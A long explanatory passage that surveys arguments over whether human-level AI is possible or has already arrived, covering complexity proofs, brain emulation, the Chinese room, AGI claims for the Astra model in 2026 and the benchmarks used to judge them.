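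Dr. Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better than chance. If people might take either of two out of ten available actions, a program that picks at random is right 20% of the time, so hers has to be right slightly more often than that. The margin can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of their length. Her method also doesn't have to work every time.

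The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable. The solver gets strings of binary digits, each labeled 0 or 1. The solver knows that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and must say which is true.

Van Rooij and colleagues show that a tractable method for Dr. Ingenia's problem would also solve this puzzle:

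1. Suppose that such a method exists.
2. Give it the examples from the puzzle, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.

This procedure would be tractable and would almost always give the right answer. No tractable procedure can do that, so the method cannot exist. Like most results of this kind, the proof assumes that certain well-studied problems are hard, which nearly all experts believe but nobody has proved. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs from people in an enormous number of situations, however convincing it seems in casual use.

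Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the mistake is in the second step. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the examples in the puzzle can follow almost any pattern, so a method could work well on human behaviour and still fail on the puzzle. The proof shows only that no tractable method can learn *every* pattern that some short, fast program could produce, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s.

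Guerzhoy points out that, with only the name of the problem changed, the same proof would apply to learning to sort ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs that networks already sort well. The proof would even apply to learning whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey, which is very easy.

Human behaviour has a lot of structure that arbitrary data lack. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow grammar. The patterns known to defeat learning look quite different. Some come from the scrambling functions used in cryptography, where changing one digit of the input changes the output beyond recognition. If people behaved like that, a trivial change in circumstances, such as the day of the week, could completely change what they do.

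Worst-case results are often a poor guide to the cases people meet in practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a network with only three units, for which it is intractable in the worst case to decide whether any choice of connection strengths would fit a given set of examples exactly. Engineers can still train networks with billions of connections, because real data are seldom that hard to fit and an approximate fit is usually enough.

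One could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes some unlearnable patterns, since a person with pen and paper can carry out almost any procedure. Guerzhoy replies that the pattern may become easy to learn if the data include the intermediate steps the person wrote down. If someone deliberately omits those steps, the problem may be unlearnable but is no longer very interesting. He does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. Settling that mathematically would require a description of human behaviour precise enough to prove things about, which nobody can yet provide.

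There is also evidence that the problem is not so hard. Children learn to behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples. Evolution has shaped their brains for this, but the proof leaves out that kind of head start. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds that a physical process on Earth did produce creatures with human language. If producing them were intractable, their existence would be almost unbelievable luck.

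Even a repaired theorem would apply only to *human-like* behaviour. A machine that reached the airport on time by a route no person would think of taking would do its job but still fail Dr. Ingenia's test.

### The argument from simulating a brain

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set out the best-known argument that human-level AI is possible. In slightly simplified form, it has three premises:

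1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI before long unless something prevents it, such as a catastrophe or a decision not to build it. He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as a human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal workings closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. If the question is only what is possible in principle, the second premise need only be that *some* computer could emulate a brain, even if nobody ever builds it.

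People who believe in an immaterial soul that affects behaviour will reject the first premise, but most of the critics discussed here do not reject it. Landgrebe and Smith call their position a strict form of materialism, and Jaeger holds that organisms break no laws of physics.

The second premise is less certain. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a suitable computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith point out that this is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. Penrose would say it is false for ordinary computers, and nobody can completely rule that out. But computers can approximate the kind of physics and chemistry that scientists have found in nerve cells, and the burden is on Penrose to find an exception.

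Landgrebe and Smith also object that a simulation would need the exact starting state of about 10<sup>26</sup> particles, which nobody could measure. But the mind is very unlikely to depend on the exact position of every particle. Brains are warm and noisy, and the connections between nerve cells often fail to pass on a signal, apparently at random. Drinking a cup of coffee changes the state of an enormous number of particles, yet people keep their common sense. Engineers simulate the air flowing over a wing without following each molecule, and a brain simulation could likewise leave out detail that doesn't affect how people think, though nobody yet knows how much.

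Small errors would still add up, so the simulation's thoughts would soon differ from the original brain's. That would be a serious problem for someone hoping to live on as a computer program, but not for human-level AI, for the reason Simon gives about hurricanes.

Landgrebe and Smith nearly concede the point. They write that simulation being possible in principle is compatible with their claim that people cannot obtain the necessary models in practice. So although they call human-level AI mathematically impossible, their reply to this argument defends a practical claim.

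The third premise is nearly true by definition, since an emulation that did not behave like a brain would not be close enough. The simulated brain would also need the body and surroundings, real or simulated, that Dreyfus considered necessary.

### How far brain emulation has come

In October 2024 a large team called FlyWire published a wiring diagram of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with 139,255 nerve cells and about 50 million connections. Researchers had cut the brain, which is smaller than a poppy seed, into about 7,000 slices and photographed them with an electron microscope. Software traced the cells from slice to slice, and people then spent years correcting its mistakes. In 2025 other teams released maps that also include the nerve cord, the fly's rough equivalent of a spinal cord.

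Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the diagram into a simple simulation of nearly the whole brain. Each simulated cell adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total is high enough. When the team switched on the cells that taste sugar, activity spread to the cell that makes a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. The simulation also predicted which other cells are involved in feeding, and experiments on living flies confirmed most of the predictions the team tested. These results are impressive because the team had not trained the simulation on any behaviour.

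But the simulation does not learn, and it leaves out hormones and most of the other chemicals that make a hungry fly act differently from a full one. It treats all cells as alike except for their connections. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated fly body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. The model gave only general commands, such as "turn", and separate software converted them into leg movements.

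The main obstacle is that a wiring diagram shows where the connections are but gives only rough clues to how strong they are or how each cell responds. Scientists have had a diagram of a small worm's 302 nerve cells since 1986, but nobody has a simulation that does everything the worm does. Training a simulated network can fill some of the gaps. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues took the wiring of the fly's visual system and adjusted the unknown values until the network could detect motion. The simulated cells then responded much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies.

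Mammals are much harder because their brains are larger. In 2025 a project called MICrONS published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, which is about a five-hundredth of the whole and contains roughly half a billion connections. The same year, researchers in Japan and America simulated a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million cells, on the supercomputer Fugaku. Nobody has a full map of a mouse's brain, so they based the wiring on general statistics, and the simulation did not reproduce the behaviour of a mouse.

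A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells and a volume of some 1.2 million cubic millimetres. When researchers imaged one cubic millimetre of human brain, the pictures took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, images of the whole brain would take up about 1.7 billion terabytes, and researchers would still have to trace the cells and measure the strength of their connections. Emulating a brain is therefore a very unlikely route to human-level AI in the near future. Language models, which do not copy a brain, are already much closer to that goal.

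### Searle's Chinese room

A computer that behaved exactly like a person might still lack a mind. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle asked readers to imagine him locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to send back, and his replies are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a native speaker. Searle is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he still doesn't understand Chinese.

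He later put the argument as three premises: programs work purely by the form of their symbols, minds have thoughts with meaning, and working with the form of symbols is not by itself enough to produce meaning. He concluded that running a program is not by itself enough to produce a mind.

Critics mostly attack the third premise, which the story of the room is meant to support. The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he does not, just as a Chinese speaker understands it although no single nerve cell in their brain does. Searle answered that if he memorized the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and would still understand nothing. His critics think that someone who had memorized such rules would have a second mind running inside him, whose understanding he could not report. People's intuitions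 about this differ, and no experiment has settled the matter.

Searle applied the same argument to a simulated brain. Suppose the man in the room opens and closes valves in a vast set of water pipes, arranged like the nerve cells of a Chinese speaker. The right answers come out, but Searle held that neither the man nor the pipes understand them. If Searle is right, the machine in Chalmers's argument might act intelligently without having thoughts or feelings. But Chalmers thinks a good enough simulation would probably be conscious. He imagines replacing someone's nerve cells one by one with tiny artificial parts that do the same job. The person's behaviour would not change, and Chalmers finds it hard to believe that their experience would fade without their noticing.

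The Chinese room argument is about understanding and experience, not behaviour. Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument cannot show that a computer would give worse ones. With good enough rules, if a traveller asked the room in Chinese how to get to the airport, its answer would include a reminder about the small child asleep upstairs. Searle did not deny that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a biological machine. Someone could still argue that a rulebook without understanding could never produce answers that good, but the Chinese room gives no evidence for that prediction about behaviour.

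## Has AI already reached human level?

By December 2026 the best AI models met some published definitions of human-level intelligence but not others. If human level means having a wide range of mental abilities and giving answers about as good as an educated person's, the models had probably reached it. They had not if a machine must also keep learning from experience, as an employee does, and work reliably without supervision.

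### The case made in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego (2026) make the best-known case that human-level AI already exists. They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. We judge whether other people understand something from what they say and how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and no single test settles it. Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines the same way.

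Johnson, writing for their university, describes three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert performance and revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think language models already converse adequately and perform like experts. For example, models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solved problems from doctoral exams, and suggested scientific hypotheses that experiments later supported. Chen and colleagues do not require models to make revolutionary discoveries, because hardly any people do.

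Their evidence about conversation includes a version of Turing's game that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, also at San Diego, ran in 2025. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the person in 73% of its five-minute games. Turing guessed in 1950 that by about 2000 a machine would fool an average questioner 30% of the time.

But GPT-4.5 scored 73% only when its instructions told it to play an introverted young person who used internet slang. Without that role, judges picked it as the human 36% of the time. Because a change of manner doubled its score, the game is better evidence of skill at impersonation than of general ability. The olympiad results and doctoral problems are more convincing evidence of general ability.

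Chen and colleagues also answer several standard objections, including the claim that intelligence needs a body. They reply that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Will Conner objects that Hawking was still an embodied human being. Hawking's case shows that someone can keep their intelligence while moving very little, but not that a mind could form without a body, which is what Dreyfus doubted.

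The four accept that language models do not set their own goals or start work unprompted. They compare the models to an Oracle of Delphi that always answers accurately, which would be intelligent even though it spoke only when asked. This is a good answer if intelligence means knowing things, but it is weaker for common sense, because a robot waiter has to notice the cockroach in the glass without being asked.

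Chen and colleagues hold that a system has a world model if it can predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A system would qualify if it predicted that a broken cup might have survived being dropped on carpet. But a system can have a world model in this sense and still use it unreliably, as the taxi network did with its map of Manhattan.

Children also learn from far fewer examples than language models do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one year. That is true of chess because the rules stay the same, but a bookkeeper who took ten years to learn each change in the tax rules couldn't keep up with her work.

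### What the critics reject

Some critics doubt the evidence that models can do what Chen and colleagues describe. Others reject the definition or deny that good answers show intelligence. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's reply in *Nature*, makes all three objections.

Their doubts about the evidence are partly justified. Companies can train models on material very similar to the tests, and high scores may not carry over to messier conditions. They cite research in which medical models stayed accurate without key information, which suggests the models were not using it, and then became unstable after small changes. Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite one estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but the gain depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI as well as on what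 it can do.

They also played down AI's proofs of open mathematical problems, saying that the proofs recombined existing techniques and that some of the problems were obscure. This view became harder to defend in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. According to OpenAI, an unreleased model produced the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then formalized and verified it.

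Quattrociocchi and his co-authors argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that people later weakened it to mean high test scores or useful work. But the idea of defining AGI by useful work is as old as the term. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, before the researcher Shane Legg suggested it for a book in the early 2000s. Gubrud's definition included being usable in industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence.

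Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, objects that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, then call it human-centred bias when critics include tasks that involve movement. They could avoid this by limiting the claim to mental tasks. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the article, criticizes Chen and colleagues for switching from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

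The dispute about inference is more philosophical. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention pigeons that learned to tell photographs with people in them from those without, including photographs they had never seen. Nobody concludes that the pigeons could reason flexibly, but we know they can't because they fail at other tasks. The example therefore supports testing a wider range of behaviour rather than giving up on behaviour as evidence. In another study they cite, language models often rated news sources much as people did, but when there was little evidence, the models stayed confident while people held back. A test that measured confidence would detect this difference.

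In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we have no explanation for people's intelligent behaviour other than intelligence, but that we do have another explanation for the behaviour of language models. Engineers built the models to predict text, and he thinks this is enough to explain what they do. He would accept a machine as an AGI only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

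However, training rewards a network for predicting text without specifying how it should do so. The Othello network was trained only to predict moves, yet it learned to track the board. Similarly, a complete account of how nerve cells work would not show that people are not intelligent. Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, but his requirement would exclude any machine we understood well enough, because every machine does what its mechanism makes it do.

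The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues on Daily Nous that a large enough table of stored replies could carry on any typed conversation without being intelligent. He accepts that the table would be absurdly large. Even a conversation of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 has 10<sup>300</sup> possible versions, and the visible universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Maudlin is right that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence, but Chen and colleagues treat them only as evidence of it, and no computer answers from a table that large.

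Maudlin's better point is that we should consider how a system came to give its answers. Someone who knows that a shop sells imitation fruit should look more closely before deciding that an apple is real. Similarly, a good exam result is weaker evidence of general ability if a model has practised on thousands of similar exams. A better test would use tasks the model could not have practised.

### "AGI has arrived"

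When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". In an interview he added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. According to Huxiu, when a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman said the term "AGI" was now more of a mission or spiritual concept and no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

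Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." He has an obvious interest in the matter. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, with another 400,000 to come. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

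OpenAI does have a definition, the one based on economically valuable work. Fried lists some of the work Astra can do, such as laying out a circuit board and drafting a tax return. But an October 2026 article in EconoTimes notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if Astra did not fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He seems to be right so far, because even Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, could not answer every easy question on Humanity's First Exam consistently.

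The AGI Society, which supports research on general intelligence, compared Astra's published results with the tests researchers have proposed since 1950. Its paper *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concludes that no test is generally accepted and notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified one. Astra's results were uneven. It scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

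Nobody had run some of the proposed tests on Astra. The society could cite only earlier GPT models for Turing's game and the Lovelace Test. A machine passes the Lovelace Test by producing something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it.

Other proposed tests require a body or a lot of time. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested the coffee test, in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. A language model could attempt this only by controlling a robot. In the robot student test, a machine enrols at a university and earns a degree. The society published its comparison a week after Astra's release, too soon for Astra to have completed a degree.

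The society also warns against adding together the abilities of different systems. Astra checked the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, but a different model produced it. Someone who wants to show that one machine has human-level intelligence cannot credit it with what the company's other machines can do.

### A bet on ten tasks

Marcus has proposed a more concrete test. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and they agree that doing eight of them would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

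Four are things they would expect of an ordinary adult:

- follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the characters' motives
- answer similar questions about a new novel
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours

Two of the tasks require an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs that cite only real cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The other four are at the limit of what the most capable people can do: writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, making a Nobel-level discovery, and turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

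Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if AI falls short by the end of 2027, and Marcus will give $2,000 if it succeeds. At those odds, Brundage would need to be at least 91% sure of winning to expect to come out ahead. The AI may be somewhat adapted to each task, using up to about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result would not depend on advances in robotics.

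Forrester objects that several of the tasks call for something closer to superintelligence. The scoring supports this objection, because a machine that did everything on the list expected of ordinary adults and experts would complete only six tasks and lose the bet. To win, it would also have to complete at least two of the four hardest. Checking proofs now looks within reach, but the machine would still have to produce a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery. Failing would therefore be weak evidence against human-level AI, though passing would be good evidence for it.

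### Ten abilities and one score

The most detailed measure is the ten-part score by Hendrycks and colleagues. They based it on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together in people. The table gives the points for each ability, out of ten:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
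| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The tests of long-term storage include remembering the name of someone introduced the day before or the ending of a novel the user shared earlier. GPT-5 lost points on retrieval because it made things up. One test question is about Napoleon's main strategy in a South African campaign that never happened.

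No newer total seems to be available. The project's page still showed GPT-5 as its latest model in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the 2025 scores. The current models would surely do better. GPT-5 got no points for working out an unstated rule from feedback, whereas Astra does this well in the ARC-AGI-3 games. But a model that stores no lasting memories cannot score above 90%. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) discuss such gaps in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. Khoja, who helped design the measure, gives a 50% chance that some model will reach 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

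*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) compares a system with a sample of people on ten abilities and keeps the results separate rather than relying on a single total. Its example profiles are of hypothetical systems, so they do not show whether any real model has reached the human median on all ten. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), another gap in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is that it does not specify whether a machine that acts only when prompted qualifies.

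Marcus also helped write this definition. Its score is based entirely on behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with his complaint that behavioural similarity gives no insight into what lies underneath.

### What the models could do by December 2026

General progress has been fast. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026, and *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November gives 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Scores rose 36 points in the first 39 months and 12 points in the next five months. But the index has no human score, so it can't show whether models have reached human level.

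The models can complete some long software tasks, but not reliably. A common way to measure their ability is by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. Huxiu puts Astra's limit at about 12 hours if it has to succeed half the time, but only 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time.

If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, the stricter requirement would cut the limit to just under four hours. The real drop is much larger, so Astra must also fail at a fair number of short tasks. An employer might use such a model for a day's programming and still want someone to check the result.

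Huxiu also describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave requests without scrutiny, and lost $62,000 in the first four months. People lose money on new shops too, but most managers would make sure someone could serve customers before approving leave.

Lasting learning is another weakness. The shorthand Astra invents for a game helps it finish that game, but the shorthand is then lost, so Astra cannot build on it in later tasks. Saved notes can make up for some of this, but a person who has worked somewhere for a year has usually changed in ways their notes don't record.

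The models have also made little progress towards setting their own goals. Coding agents break a job into steps and decide what to do next, but somebody normally gives them the job. This doesn't stop them from doing most office work, because employees also get their main tasks from other people. The models would fall short of human level on this point only if human level includes deciding for oneself what is worth doing.

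Blaise Agüera y Arcas thought AI had become general well before these results. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, which he wrote with Peter Norvig for Noema in 2023, compares language models to ENIAC, the computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people could program it for all sorts of tasks, and later machines improved on it without changing that basic property. The comparison works well if "general" means able to attempt almost anything, but less well for "human-level", which also depends on how well the machine performs.

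Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, argued in 2023 that gradually improving language models was not a practical route to human-level AI, though they could form part of a larger system. He blamed their weaknesses on their basic design. The models' gains since then count against his doubts about gradual improvement, but their lack of lasting memory fits his diagnosis. Joscha Bach's standard rules out a language model that had to read the whole internet first, even if it can now do everything a person can.

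### Facts and words

Huxiu suggests that the disagreement proves AGI has not arrived, since people would stop arguing if it had. But people who define AGI differently could agree on every fact about Astra and still argue about what to call it. Further tests can settle some of the disputes in the table, but others depend on how people choose to define intelligence.

| Definition or test | Verdict in December 2026 | What people still dispute |
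|---|---|---|
| Able to attempt almost any mental task (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Met since about 2023 | Words: whether breadth is enough |
| Seeming human in a five-minute typed conversation | Met by GPT-4.5, when playing a role | Mostly words: whether this shows intelligence |
| As broadly competent as individual people (Chen and colleagues) | Probably met | Both: how reliable the models are, and whether aims and a body matter |
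| Learning as efficiently as people (ARC Prize) | Met in simple games, not shown elsewhere | Facts: whether it carries over to real life |
| Outperforming people at most valuable work (OpenAI) | Not shown | Facts: how well models do whole jobs |
| All the abilities of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not met by GPT-5; no total for newer models | Facts: what they would score, especially on memory |
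| Eight of ten hard tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Open until the end of 2027 | Facts: which tasks AI can do |
| Reliable, flexible and self-directed in new situations (Quattrociocchi and colleagues) | Not met | Both: how large the gaps are, and whether self-direction is necessary |
| Behaviour that the known mechanism cannot explain (Vannacci) | Not met | Words: whether an explanation rules out intelligence |
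| Able to do, or learn to do, an ordinary person's range of mental tasks | Close, but not shown for lasting learning and reliability | Mostly facts: whether models can keep what they learn and avoid simple mistakes |
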